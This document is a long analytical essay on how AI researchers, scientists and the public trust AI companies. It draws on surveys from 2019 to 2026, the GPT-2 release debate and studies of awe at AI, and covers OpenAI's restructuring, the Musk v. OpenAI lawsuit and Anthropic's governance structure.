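By October 2023, the heads of large AI companies were publicly calling for regulation. Axios' *Expert survey*, which the news site ran with the research firm Generation Lab and Syracuse University, polled 216 computer science professors from 67 of the top 100 American programmes. It found that 56% considered the executives "extremely" or "somewhat" disingenuous in these calls.

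Of the surveys of researchers, this one comes closest to measuring suspicion, because its question is whether the executives meant what they said. The answers don't show why the professors doubted them. Axios connected the result to a theory popular among critics of the industry, that companies such as Google, Microsoft and OpenAI wanted rules that smaller competitors would struggle to meet. A professor could equally have thought that the executives didn't want regulation at all, and felt free to ask for it because they expected Congress to pass none.

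The headline told readers not to trust tech CEOs on AI, and the article opened by saying that most of these experts considered them dishonest and untrustworthy. That claim is broader than the published figure, which covers only what executives said on one subject. The 56% majority is also narrow. Even if the 216 respondents had been a random sample, the margin of error would be 6.6 points, so the true share could be just below half.

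Of the same professors, 72% were at least somewhat optimistic about how AI would turn out, so at least 28% must have been both optimistic about AI and sceptical of the executives (56 + 72 − 100). Some may have expected universities, governments or competition to restrain the companies.

### American AI experts in 2024

Between August and October 2024, Pew Research Center asked 1,013 AI experts living in the United States how much confidence they had in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly. *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) reports that 55% of the experts had little or no confidence, compared with 59% of the public.

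The experts and the public differed much more on most questions about AI itself. Among the experts, 47% were more excited than concerned about AI in daily life, compared with 11% of the public, and 56% expected it to be good for the country over the next 20 years, compared with 17%. If distrust of the companies came mainly from fear of the technology, the experts should have trusted them much more than the public did.

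Nearly all the experts (98%) had used a chatbot, compared with only a third of the public. The experts knew much more about AI but were only slightly more confident in the companies, which is further evidence against the idea that people distrust a new technology's makers out of ignorance.

Among the experts at colleges and universities, 60% had little or no confidence in the companies, compared with 39% of those in private businesses. The gap was much smaller when the same experts rated the US government's ability to regulate AI, at 56% against 48%. A general distrust among academics might therefore account for eight of the 21 points, leaving 13 that are specific to companies.

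Nearly four in ten experts at private businesses lacked confidence in companies like those they worked for, or in their competitors. In a follow-up interview, one of them told McClain and colleagues that companies have "a ton of responsibility" but don't give it enough weight when deciding what to pursue and how fast to release it. Most of these experts probably didn't work for a lab, since private businesses also include companies such as banks that have machine learning teams, so the survey can't show what lab employees thought.

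The overall 55% is not a reliable estimate of the whole profession's view. Pew had no reliable figures for the make-up of the field, so it left the answers unweighted, and the total depends on who replied. If university and industry experts had answered in equal numbers, the total would have been close to 50%. Pew also drew its sample from 21 conferences, some of them on policy, ethics and social science, so its "experts" include people who study the effects of AI without building it.

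### Hype, power and training data

University College London ran a much bigger survey in June and July 2024. It showed what researchers held against companies, though it had no general question about trusting them. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) analysed 4,260 responses from people around the world who had posted AI papers online since 2020. About three-quarters of these respondents worked in universities or research organisations. The reported response rate of 7.6% counts everyone who started the questionnaire, but the people in the final analysis make up about 4% of the 99,516 invited.

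One open-ended question was "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The research team sorted 3,718 answers into about 50 categories. Relatively few people named the companies as their main worry. Concentration of power came up in 3.9% of answers, the pursuit of profit in 3.2% and the conduct of big technology companies in 2.1%. An answer could fall into several categories, so these three together account for at most 9.2% of answers, compared with 10.6% for malicious use alone.

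These figures are a poor guide to how many researchers distrusted the companies. A researcher who could name only one worry might have chosen disinformation while also distrusting Meta. The categories also overlap. One answer classed under malicious use listed "profit-hungry corporations" alongside criminals and armies. The figures do show that the companies were not the main worry for most researchers.

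Hype was the main worry for 5.1% of respondents, but they may not all have been thinking of the labs. The category covers exaggerated claims about AI by anyone, and the example answer in the paper includes the complaint that "people overhype it". People who worked in firms mentioned hype more often than academics (7% against 4%), perhaps because they had to deal with customers and managers who expected too much. Among researchers who did not think artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that matches people at most tasks) was inevitable, 10% named hype, compared with 2% of those who did. Whether researchers thought the labs' predictions were exaggerated probably depended on whether they expected them to come true.

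Far more of the researchers were critical when they had specific statements to agree or disagree with. A majority agreed that the technology industry "plays too big a role in setting priorities for AI research". The team's first full report, *Visions, values, voices* (UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation, 2025), listed this among its main findings. Academics have a stake in this, since they compete with industry for influence over the field. The complaint is also about power, and someone could make it while believing that every lab was honest.

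About one in four researchers thought AI companies should be free to train their models on any publicly available text or images. More than 65% wanted companies to get the creator's explicit permission or let creators opt out. The labs had trained their models on enormous amounts of web text, mostly without asking, so these researchers were objecting to what was close to standard practice. Among academics, 47% supported requiring explicit permission, compared with 43% in industry, a difference O’Donovan and colleagues did not consider significant.

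Among people who gave an opinion, researchers were about as strict as the British public. In an earlier poll, 37% of the public chose explicit permission, but a quarter answered "don't know", compared with 5% of the researchers. Without those answers, the public's figure rises to 49%, almost exactly the same as the researchers'.

As in the American surveys, most of these researchers were positive about AI. Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* reports that 54% saw more benefits than risks, 33% saw them as roughly equal and 9% saw more risks. Four in ten disagreed that AI should be developed as quickly as possible, while 29% agreed. Tech Brew also noted that the survey predated reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. Researchers' views on hype in particular may have changed, because AI has since done many things that sceptics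 in 2024 thought were far away.

### Why universities and industry differ

Working for a company might make people trust companies more, because they see how colleagues make decisions and because their salary and reputation depend on the firm. But the 21-point gap in Pew's survey could exist even if nobody changed their mind. Zhang and colleagues noted that AI researchers can pick employers whose values match their own. A new PhD who thinks OpenAI is reckless, for example, is less likely to apply there.

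The choice of jobs would not have to depend very strongly on trust. Pew's published percentages imply roughly three university experts for each one in industry, if the smaller groups are left out. For every 1,000 experts, that gives the following:

| Confidence in companies | University | Private business | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little or none | 456 | 94 | 550 |
| All other answers | 304 | 146 | 450 |
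| Total | 760 | 240 | 1,000 |

Of the 550 researchers with little or no confidence in companies, 17% work in private business, compared with 32% of the other 450. If people who had at least some confidence in companies were about twice as likely to take a job in one, that alone would produce the whole gap.

Researchers also join labs for reasons that have little to do with trust. The Information reported in July 2026 that a line of young AI PhDs constantly surrounded OpenAI's booth at ICML in Seoul, one of the two conferences whose authors answered the 2019 survey. Some may have admired the company, while others may have wanted the pay or access to more computing power than any university can offer. Staff protests and open letters at several labs have also shown that employees do not always trust their employers.

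The 2019 data allow a partial check because Zhang and colleagues published separate scores for academic and industry researchers. On average, academics gave the seven American and British companies 1.20 and industry researchers gave them 1.09. Academics also rated OpenAI higher (1.55 against 1.21), although only 19 industry researchers rated it. Industry researchers rated Facebook higher (0.74 against 0.56). These scores don't show a reliable difference between the groups, and workplace had no significant effect on trust across all the organisations in the survey.

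The gap may have opened between 2019 and 2024, perhaps as the labs became richer and more secretive and academics fell behind, but differences between the questions could produce the same result. In 2019 industry researchers rated companies by name, most of them competitors of their employer. Pew asked about "U.S. companies" as a whole, and an expert at an American company could have had their own workplace in mind. Loyalty to an employer would therefore raise the answers to Pew's question much more than the 2019 scores.

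None of these surveys covered the same researchers both before and after they moved to a lab, so they can't separate the effect of choosing a job from the effect of doing it.

The movement of researchers into industry also makes changes in trust harder to measure. Suppose researchers who trust the labs join them and then stop publishing because the labs keep their work secret. Surveys that find respondents through published papers would reach fewer of these researchers, and average trust would appear to fall although nobody had changed their mind. O'Donovan and colleagues had a related worry, that researchers would become harder to hear from as companies took over more of the field.

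### What can be inferred without a repeat of the 2019 survey

Nobody appears to have repeated the 2019 question about named labs with the same kind of researchers, so it is impossible to say whether their trust in OpenAI, Google or any other lab has fallen, or by how much.

The closest equivalent from 2026 is a poll by SciPinion, which collects scientists' opinions. It asked which AI company respondents trusted. The 229 answers came from scientists in general, some of whom mainly used chatbots to tidy up their writing. Many chose a company because its product worked well. One trusted Google because they couldn't remember Gemini ever giving a false answer, and others chose ChatGPT because it was easy to use. A few cited the companies' conduct, including one who preferred Anthropic on ethical grounds. Most of these reasons have nothing to do with serving the public interest, which was the subject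 of the 2019 question.

Other recent work covers AI researchers but not their trust in the labs. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that the publication Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers in October 2026, and that nearly four in ten wanted to slow the development of the most advanced systems. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) apparently describes the same poll, but reports that more than half favoured slowing or stopping. Researchers might want a slowdown because they distrust the labs, or because they think nobody could build such systems safely at the current pace.

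Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) graded labs by name and gave none better than a C- for preparing against existential risks. The institute is a non-profit that campaigns for stricter control of AI. Its grades are a panel's assessment of whether the labs deserve trust and don't show how many researchers trust them.

Comparing the older surveys with each other doesn't help much either. If half the researchers in 2019 had answered "not too much" about OpenAI and the other half "a fair amount", its average would have been 1.50. The distrustful half would then be close to the 55% in Pew's 2024 survey who had little or no confidence. The 2019 average for the six American companies was lower, at 1.13, which suggests that a larger share of researchers distrusted a typical company. So the two surveys are compatible with a fall in trust, no change or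 a small rise.

AI researchers' limited trust in the companies predates ChatGPT and the commercial race that followed. No company had "a fair amount" of their trust in 2019, when OpenAI's best-known model was GPT-2. In the 2023 poll, many American professors doubted the sincerity of AI executives on at least one subject. Nobody had asked about that in 2019, so it is unclear whether the doubt was new.

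To be comparable, a repeat survey would need a similar mix of respondents as well as the same wording. In 2019, researchers who had taken their first degree in China gave Western companies an average rating of 1.56, while those who had taken it in the United States gave them 1.16. That difference is more than twice OpenAI's lead over Google, so a change in who attends the conferences could look like a change of opinion. With about as many ratings as before, a new survey could detect a change in OpenAI's score only if it was larger than about 0.22, such as a fall from 1.50 to below 1.28. Anthropic and xAI would have no earlier scores for comparison, since neither existed in 2019.

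## Whether early amazement at new models held suspicion back

Two pieces of evidence count against the idea that most people were too amazed by early models to look hard at the companies behind them, and became more critical once the novelty had gone. Researchers accused OpenAI of seeking publicity in 2019, within days of the first language model to astonish a wide audience. Americans also trusted businesses' use of AI less a few months after ChatGPT's launch than they did two years later.

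Amazement here means surprise and wonder at what a new model can do. It differs from hype, which is an exaggerated claim about a product, and from admiration for a company. A person can be astonished that a chatbot wrote a sonnet and still think its owners are dishonest. Amazement probably raises people's opinion of a lab's competence, but competence is only one of the three judgements behind trust, and people can judge a lab competent without being surprised. An engineer may think a lab is very good at its work because its latest model does exactly what she expected.

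Set out in steps, the argument is:

1. Early models amazed people.
2. Amazed people thought better of the labs, or scrutinised them less.
3. The amazement wore off.
4. Suspicion therefore rose.

Amazement at a new model could reduce suspicion of the lab that built it in two ways. People who liked the model might also think well of the lab, or they might be too absorbed in the model to think about the lab. Both effects are hard to test because they depend on what people would have thought if the models had been dull. A good experiment would show a striking new model to a random half of a group and then ask everyone how far they trust the lab that built it, but nobody appears to have run one. The available evidence is what people said when the models came out, polls from around the same time, and studies of who finds AI magical.

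### GPT-2 and the charge of a publicity stunt

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue a prompt for several paragraphs and mostly stay on topic. It released only a much smaller version because it feared people would use the full model to produce deceptive or abusive text in bulk. Larger versions followed in stages, and the full model came out that November. According to Axios' *Keeping AI away from the bad guys*, OpenAI was the first major research group known to have kept AI work secret for safety reasons.

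Howard, who co-founded the AI teaching group fast.ai, wrote a day after OpenAI announced GPT-2 that every layperson he had spoken to had reacted with "stunned amazement" (*Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, 2019). He thought they were right to be impressed, but he reported that academic language researchers had mostly reacted badly. They said that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI was withholding it only to make it seem special.

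Several well-known researchers publicly criticized the release of OpenAI's text generator. François Chollet, who created the popular software library Keras, was among those who called it a fear-mongering publicity stunt, VentureBeat's *Experts say OpenAI’s controversial model is a potential threat to society* reported. The language researcher Matt Gardner complained that journalists had seen the large model under embargo while no researchers he knew of had. The Next Web's *Who’s afraid of OpenAI’s big bad text generator* quotes him as concluding that OpenAI had caused the media storm on purpose: "Yes, they intentionally blew it up."

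KDnuggets' *OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019) sets out the theory behind these accusations, which is that OpenAI knew news outlets would cover a dangerous AI more than an ordinary one. On this theory, withholding the model would bring alarming headlines, which would make the lab better known and its safety work look more valuable. This is suspicion in the strict sense, since the critics discounted a safety warning because of the motive they saw behind it.

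The machine learning researcher Zachary Lipton criticized OpenAI's decision to keep GPT-2 private in a blog post that Zeus News carries. He found the model's results "interesting but not surprising" and thought any of dozens of labs could have matched them within a month or two. If so, withholding the model achieved little. Lipton allowed that OpenAI's staff might have been genuinely worried, but he accused the lab of habitually using its blog to push immature work into the news. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, told another critic, Anima Anandkumar, that the lab feared people would use the model to impersonate others or fabricate news.

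Some writers gave OpenAI credit for its restraint, and their reasons did not depend on amazement at the model. MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) described researchers as split between those who saw a smart precaution and those who saw a publicity stunt. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* defended the decision to withhold the full model because it could produce endless short, varied comments in support of any cause, which readers would struggle to recognise as fake. Lawfare credited OpenAI with being open about what it was releasing and withholding.

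The best example of amazement holding suspicion back is a comment under Lipton's post. A reader who directed a communication and health centre at Northwestern University wrote that he had fallen for the hype "to a certain extent" and that the post had brought him back to reality. He still thought insiders had lost sight of how remarkable these systems were. His amazement made him less critical for only a few days, until an expert's criticism corrected it.

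Most experts were not amazed, and they became suspicious partly because everyone else was. When a lab gets headlines for work that its peers consider routine, those peers tend to wonder whether it wanted the headlines. Some people were both impressed and wary. The machine learning engineer Chip Huyen, quoted by Packt Hub, praised the paper on the day it came out and asked in the same message whether OpenAI was turning into "Closed AI".

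Researchers in general may have distrusted OpenAI less than the row on Twitter suggests. Two of the critics, Chollet at Google and Anandkumar at Nvidia, worked for companies with their own AI ambitions. When Zhang and colleagues surveyed researchers seven months later, respondents trusted OpenAI at least as much as any other company, though their trust was limited. They answered before GPT-3 existed, so they cannot have been wary of the labs because chatbots had lost their novelty.

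### GPT-3, and who was able to check it

OpenAI announced GPT-3 in May 2020 and began selling access in June. A Bloomberg report, quoted in Slashdot's *Trillions of Words Analyzed, OpenAI Sets Loose AI Language Colossus*, said the product's abilities seemed to "border on wizardry at times". Enthusiasm grew so quickly that in July Altman called the hype "way too much" on Twitter and said the model still made silly mistakes.

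Marcus and Davis, who criticised the name "foundation model" a year later, were not amazed by GPT-3. In a magazine article in August 2020, they described it as a fluent talker with no idea what it was talking about. They also complained that OpenAI, despite its name, kept putting off their requests for access.

Their complaint suggests that GPT-3 may have escaped some scrutiny because OpenAI restricted access to it. At first only a small number of developers could use the model, so most people knew it from examples that enthusiasts had picked, and sceptics had no way to test the claims. These restrictions could explain any lack of scrutiny just as well as amazement could.

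### ChatGPT, GPT-4 and the letter calling for a pause

ChatGPT let anyone try a model. In *Should GPT exist?*, a blog post from February 2023, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson came close to arguing that amazement held suspicion back. He asked how anyone could stop being fascinated "for long enough to be angry", and compared the moment to the birth of a first child. Aaronson was working on safety at OpenAI at the time, so he was not a neutral observer. His question also makes sense only because many people were already angry, less than three months after the launch.

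OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. Eight days later, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all labs to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people eventually signed it, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and Musk, who was setting up his own lab. The letter said that labs were in an out-of-control race to build systems that not even their creators could understand or reliably control, and that decisions about building them should not be left to unelected technology leaders.

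Many signatories of the pause letter must have wanted more control over GPT-4's maker partly because the model impressed them. Someone who considered it a toy would have had little reason to ask for a pause. This was not everyone's reason, since Marcus also signed and had long thought such models unreliable. The letter questioned whether the labs could control their models and whether they had the right to decide for everybody else. It did not accuse them of lying, so a person could sign it while believing that Altman was sincere. Altman replied in April that he agreed with parts of the letter but that it lacked technical nuance about where a pause was needed.

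Bender, Gebru and two colleagues criticized the letter because they thought its talk of powerful digital minds was itself hype, and they wanted regulators to deal with the harm that companies were already doing. They had distrusted the labs for years without being amazed by the models. By the spring of 2023, the labs had prominent critics both among people who found the technology astonishing and among people who thought it overrated.

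The public was not especially trusting either. Trust in businesses on AI was lower in Gallup's first poll, in May 2023, than in any since. If amazement had been protecting companies, trust should have been highest then. Trust might have been lower still without the amazement, but nobody can check that. The amazement may also have peaked around Christmas 2022, before Gallup first asked, but an effect that disappeared within six months would be too brief to explain much of what has happened since 2018.

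Edelman's figures support the argument better, since trust in AI companies fell between its last two readings, but its samples are too small for a single year's change to mean much. Much of the overall decline also came before ChatGPT, when most Americans had not yet seen a model that might amaze them.

### People who know less about AI find it more magical

Marketing research offers better evidence for a link between wonder and goodwill. In *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025) examined whether people who know less about AI are keener to use it. In four small polls, most people predicted that those who know more would be keener. So did all 36 executives surveyed at a European insurance company.

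One theory is that people who understand less about AI are more willing to use it because they are more likely to be awed by it. For example, a model can judge whether a joke is funny by matching patterns, without having a sense of humour. Someone who doesn't know this may feel that they have seen magic, because the task seems to need human qualities.

Tully and colleagues tested this in seven studies. In most of them, people took a multiple-choice test about AI and then answered questions about using it. The table shows correlations for six of the studies, calculated from the published test statistics with the formula r = t / √(t² + df), where t is the size of an effect divided by its standard error and df is slightly less than the number of people or countries.

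| Who took part | What counted as being receptive to AI | Correlation with knowledge of AI |
|---|---|---|
| 27 countries | Four questions about AI products, including one on trusting companies that use AI | −0.60 |
| 234 undergraduates | Willingness to use AI for written assignments | −0.23 |
| 401 online workers | Use of AI tools in the past six months | −0.28 |
| 1,006 US adults | Preferring AI to a human for five tasks | −0.32 |
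| 1,000 online respondents | The same four questions as for countries | −0.07 |
| 1,099 online workers | Preferring AI to a human for 26 tasks | −0.19 |

The direction is the same every time, but most of these measures are not about trust in a lab. A student who would let ChatGPT write an essay about the First World War may have no opinion of OpenAI. In the closest item, people say whether they trust companies that use AI as much as other companies. Like Gallup's question, it covers banks and retailers as well as labs, and it is only one of four questions in the score.

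The country comparison provides little evidence about individuals. It combines an index of each country's AI talent with an Ipsos survey from late 2021, a year before ChatGPT. If one country's talent score was twice another's, the average share of its people who agreed with the four statements tended to be about six percentage points lower (8.80 × ln 2 ≈ 6.1). After Tully and colleagues adjusted for life expectancy, education and income, the difference was about four points. The trust question showed the same pattern when analysed separately. But countries with many AI specialists differ from others in many ways, including how much their citizens trust companies of any kind.

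When individuals answered the same four questions, the link between knowledge of AI and receptiveness to it almost disappeared. The correlation was −0.07, so knowledge accounted for about half of 1% of the differences in receptiveness between people. Knowledge was more strongly correlated with awe (−0.21). The statistical path from low knowledge to receptiveness, through seeing AI as magical and feeling awe, was statistically distinguishable from zero but small. Someone who got four fewer answers right out of 17 would be about 0.1 to 0.2 points more receptive by this path, on a seven-point scale.

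People who knew less about AI felt more awe, but they also rated it as less capable and were more afraid of what it would do to humanity. The overall link was so weak because the fear and the low opinion of AI's abilities partly offset the awe. Since the same people felt both awe and fear, there is no reason to expect someone who finds AI magical to be relaxed about the companies building it.

The effect also depended on the task. In the last study, 1,006 members of a consumer panel chose between AI and a human for various jobs. People who knew less about AI were keener to use it for tasks that call on human qualities, such as writing an opinion piece, while people who knew more were keener to use it for tasks such as checking facts. This supports the idea that AI appeals to people who know less about it because it seems magical, since they were less keen on it for tasks that didn't seem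 magical.

None of the studies changed how much awe people felt and then measured the effect. People who already like AI may be more willing to say that it gives them goosebumps. Tully and colleagues suggest that receptiveness could fall as the public learns more about AI, which would have to happen for the amazement argument to hold, but they did not follow anyone over time.

Other researchers have found that people who know more about AI are more positive about it. *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* (Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen, 2025) cites German studies in which better-informed people saw lower risks and greater benefits, and an American study in which computing students were more positive than the public. These and the earlier findings could both be true if people who understand AI think better of it in general but are more selective about when to use it. The paper also cites work that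 distinguishes trust in a technology, which depends on how well it performs, from trust in the people and institutions developing it, which depends on their intentions. A model that seems magical could increase trust in the technology without changing trust in its developers.

Wonder may even lead to suspicion later. The American Marketing Association's *Those Who Know Less About AI Are More Likely to Adopt It* (2025), which summarises the research for marketers, warns that promoting the "magic" of AI may lead consumers to overestimate it. A customer who believed the advertising and then caught a chatbot inventing a reference might well blame the company. The studies of awe did not examine how people react after being disappointed.

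### Metaphors for AI in the year and a half after ChatGPT

Nobody has tracked amazement directly, but the metaphors that Cheng and colleagues collected give some idea of it. In 12 of the 16 months from May 2023 to August 2024, they asked roughly 1,000 Americans a month for the best metaphor for how AI works. Genies and wizards, gods, and characters from folklore together made up about 6% of the 11,790 valid answers. More people compared AI to a tool, a brain, a search engine or an assistant than to all of these combined.

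The sense of magic did not obviously fade over the period. Comparisons to a god became more common, though there were only 141 of them, and comparisons to a genie showed no significant change. The one sign of disenchantment was that the metaphors implied 8% less competence by the end, even as they became much warmer. The data begin six months after ChatGPT's launch, so they could have missed a brief period of amazement early on.

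Cheng and colleagues measured trust in AI, not in its makers. They asked people whether AI would produce accurate output, have a positive effect on most people, and be safe and secure to use. These questions adapt the three judgements in Mayer and colleagues' model (ability, goodwill and integrity) to a technology. Adjusted for AI use, age and other characteristics, trust rose over the period by about 0.16 points, presumably on the same five-point scale as the questions. The increase is small, but the amazement argument would suggest a fall.

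Magical metaphors also did not reliably predict trust. People who compared AI to a god trusted it slightly more than others did (by 0.16 points), while those who compared it to a genie trusted it no more than anyone else. Women and non-binary people chose the genie more often than men did and trusted AI less. Non-white participants also chose it more often than white participants did, but they trusted AI more.

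The largest difference was among the 57 people who compared AI to a thief. Their trust was 0.60 points lower, almost four times the "god" effect. Some of them mentioned stolen writing and art, and others mentioned stolen jobs. In this survey, believing that AI takes things from people mattered more for trust than finding it magical.

### Amazement and suspicion among mathematicians in 2026

AI models can continue to amaze people as they improve. Many mathematicians, for example, had little reason to be amazed until 2026. In February of that year, Computational Complexity (2026), a blog about theoretical computer science, quoted the mathematician Martin Hairer as saying that mathematics was "actually quite 'safe'". Hairer had not seen a language model come up with a genuinely new idea. The post agreed but warned that this could change quickly.

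In May, an OpenAI model disproved a well-known conjecture by Paul Erdős about distances between points. Ten further advances in mathematics and computer science followed in August. In September, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, though credit for it is disputed. On 6 October, the company released more than 700 solutions to other open problems.

In *Early career researcher responses to AI in math*, Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff (2026) surveyed 268 graduate students and postdocs from nearly 60 institutions. The survey ran from 17 September to 8 October, so almost everyone answered before the October release. Of the respondents, 69.9% thought their chance of staying in academic mathematics had fallen over the previous couple of months. The three organisers, who are at MIT, spread the survey through colleagues, mailing lists and group chats, and describe it as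 an informal temperature check. People with strong feelings about AI were probably more likely to respond.

The survey's questions covered careers, research and the future of the field, but not trust in the labs, so the 69.9% figure does not measure suspicion. A student could expect OpenAI's models to end their career and still think the company was honest.

Some of the written comments do express suspicion, though. One respondent wrote of "Labs using my dream problems to train their kraken". Another thought that the businesses behind these tools were not acting in the interests of mathematics, and that people with a financial motive wanted to present AI as all-powerful and separate from the human work it learned from. A third objected to the survey's phrase "proof digestion", believing AI companies had introduced it. Brandenberger and colleagues published a random half of the comments, and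 most of those are about jobs, motivation and learning and do not mention the companies.

In 2019, Lipton and other language researchers suspected OpenAI because they thought it was making a fuss about an ordinary model. Mathematicians who resent the labs today have a different complaint, and most of them take it for granted that the models are powerful. Under the definition Mayer and colleagues use, trust requires a person to have something to lose. A doctoral student has a great deal to lose if a lab's model can solve their thesis problem before they do, even if the lab means no harm. A lab's goodwill and integrity therefore matter more as it looks more competent.

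Even here, people can be suspicious of AI without being amazed by it. One respondent called AI "deeply incompetent at original research" and still objected to it on ethical grounds. People who are amazed also don't always become suspicious. Another respondent was annoyed with mathematicians who had signed a declaration criticising AI in their field, and thought they should have stayed up all night enjoying the Navier–Stokes proof instead.

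The threat to people's careers may explain more of the bad feeling than amazement does. One respondent would have been "extremely excited" about AI in mathematics without worries about jobs, funding and the environment. Another would have preferred never to use it but felt forced to, because competitors were using it to speed up their research. Both could have reacted similarly to a model that was useful and cheap but not amazing.

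## Suspicion about money and power

Suspicion about money and power is the belief that a lab will put profit or control before its stated mission, such as benefiting humanity. It is a form of doubt about the lab's goodwill. The young mathematician who thought that AI businesses were not acting in the interests of mathematics also doubted their goodwill.

Suspecting a lab's motives is different from accusing it of lying or incompetence. Suppose a lab announced that it was cutting its safety tests short because investors wanted a new model out by Christmas. The announcement would be honest, and the lab's engineers might be excellent, but anyone who had suspected its motives would feel vindicated.

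Profit and power are also separate worries. The Sentience Institute's question about safety and profits addressed profit, and Anthropic's question about who should make decisions on AI came closer to addressing power. Johnson (2026) combined the two in *How America's AI Trust Issues Could Impact the Midterms*, writing that most American voters don't trust the leaders of AI companies to decide in society's best interests.

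### OpenAI's changes of structure

OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit controlled by a board of directors. It had no owners, and nobody could take a share of any surplus. Musk gave it $38 million in its early years. In early 2018 he proposed taking control of it, either by holding a majority stake in a new for-profit subsidiary or by merging it into his car company, Tesla, according to International Business Times Australia's *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026). Altman and two other founders, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, refused, and Musk left the board that year.

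In 2019, OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary controlled by the non-profit, and Microsoft invested $1 billion. Investors and employees could make money up to a cap, which for the first investors was 100 times what they had put in. Anything beyond that would go to the non-profit. The cap was generous, since someone who invested $10 million could receive $1 billion before it had any effect.

TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* explains that the directors still had no duty to increase profits for shareholders, an arrangement Altman had helped design. But when they fired him in November 2023, Microsoft, venture capitalists and employees with valuable equity pressed for his return, and he was back within five days.

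In October 2025 OpenAI completed a second restructuring. The for-profit arm became a public benefit corporation, a type of company whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests with a stated public purpose. The caps on investors' returns were removed. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, held about 26% of the new company, Microsoft held about 27%, and employees and other investors held the rest.

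| From | Who controls OpenAI | Who may profit |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | The non-profit's board | Nobody |
| 2019 | The same board, which also controls a for-profit subsidiary | Investors and employees, up to a cap |
| October 2025 | The Foundation, which appoints every director of the company | All shareholders, including the Foundation, without a cap |

The non-profit has formally kept final control throughout, but the limit on private gain has been removed. Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor, doubts that the Foundation's control means much. Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, describes a paper on AI companies' governance that Fried wrote with Idan Reiter. The Foundation's safety committee can veto decisions that affect safety, but nearly every Foundation director also sits on the company's board, and Gioino reports that Altman picked the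 current board. Foundation directors are unlikely to veto a plan they have already approved as directors of the company.

Critics also pointed out that OpenAI had removed the word "safely" from its mission statement. Fried thought this mattered little, because state attorneys general still require the Foundation to attend to safety. He was more concerned that OpenAI might ask the attorneys general to loosen the 2025 agreement if its structure deterred investors from buying shares in a public offering.

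### Musk v. OpenAI

Musk sued OpenAI, Altman and Brockman in 2024, alleging that they had unjustly enriched themselves and had breached a charitable trust by turning an organisation he had funded as a charity into a commercial one. He also accused Microsoft of helping them. He wanted the court to remove Altman and Brockman from their posts and dismantle the for-profit company. Ruwitch (2026) reports that he also sought up to $150 billion for OpenAI's non-profit rather than for himself.

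On 18 May 2026, after a three-week trial in Oakland, California, a nine-person jury found that Musk had sued too late. The law allowed three years for the charitable trust claim and two for unjust enrichment, which put the cut-off dates at August 2021 and August 2022. Musk said he had grasped the full extent of the change only in 2023. The jury was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers agreed with it and dismissed the case. She said that "a substantial amount of evidence" supported the finding (Gold and Delouya, 2026, *Musk loses case against OpenAI*).

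The court never decided whether OpenAI's founders had misused Musk's donations or broken promises to him. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI wins courtroom battle as jury rejects Musk lawsuit* notes that jurors would have reached those questions only if he had sued in time. Musk called the outcome a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal. OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, said the jury had confirmed that the lawsuit was a hypocritical attempt to sabotage a competitor, but the jury made no finding about Musk's motives.

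The verdict weakens the accusation that OpenAI hid its commercial plans, at least from Musk, because the jury found that he knew about the conduct in question as early as 2021. It has no bearing on whether OpenAI put profit first, since a company can do that openly.

OpenAI's lawyers answered that charge at trial by arguing that nobody had made a binding agreement to keep it a pure non-profit, and that advanced AI needs billions of dollars' worth of computing, according to International Business Times UK's *Elon Musk Refuses to Accept OpenAI Lawsuit Defeat* (2026). They also said that Musk had pushed for a for-profit company so that OpenAI could compete with Google. Two law professors testified that they saw no problem with the for-profit arm. CBS News' *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* reports that this arm had generated around $200 billion in value for the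 non-profit, which is close to the value of a 26% stake in a company valued at $852 billion.

A foundation with $200 billion can do far more good than a research charity that has run out of money. But if most of its wealth is in OpenAI shares, it loses money when the company does badly, so it has a large financial interest in the company's profit even though it is supposed to put the mission first.

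People who discount what OpenAI says because of its interests have the same reason to discount what Musk says about it. He had tried to take control of OpenAI, and he started the rival lab xAI the year before he sued.

### Anthropic's trust and its founders' votes

Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, had written most of the charter that committed OpenAI to safe development. He and his six co-founders gave Anthropic a different structure. Like OpenAI, it is a public benefit corporation, but a separate Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of its directors. Anthropic described this arrangement in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed on 26 October 2026 to sell shares to the public.

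The trust has five trustees with no financial stake in Anthropic, and it can elect and remove four of the seven directors. The founders jointly hold a special share with 50.1% of the votes on most other matters, including the election of the other three directors. Members of the public get one vote per share. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, each founder also has about 1.6% of the votes through ordinary shares. This brings the founders' combined total to roughly 61% of the votes, though they own only about a tenth of the company.

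That tenth was worth about $150 billion at the offer price of $83 a share, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026). Each founder sold about 3.4 million shares in the November offering for about $280 million. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* reports that the founders have pledged to give 80% of their equity to charity. If they do, they will have about $30 billion left, or just over $4 billion each.

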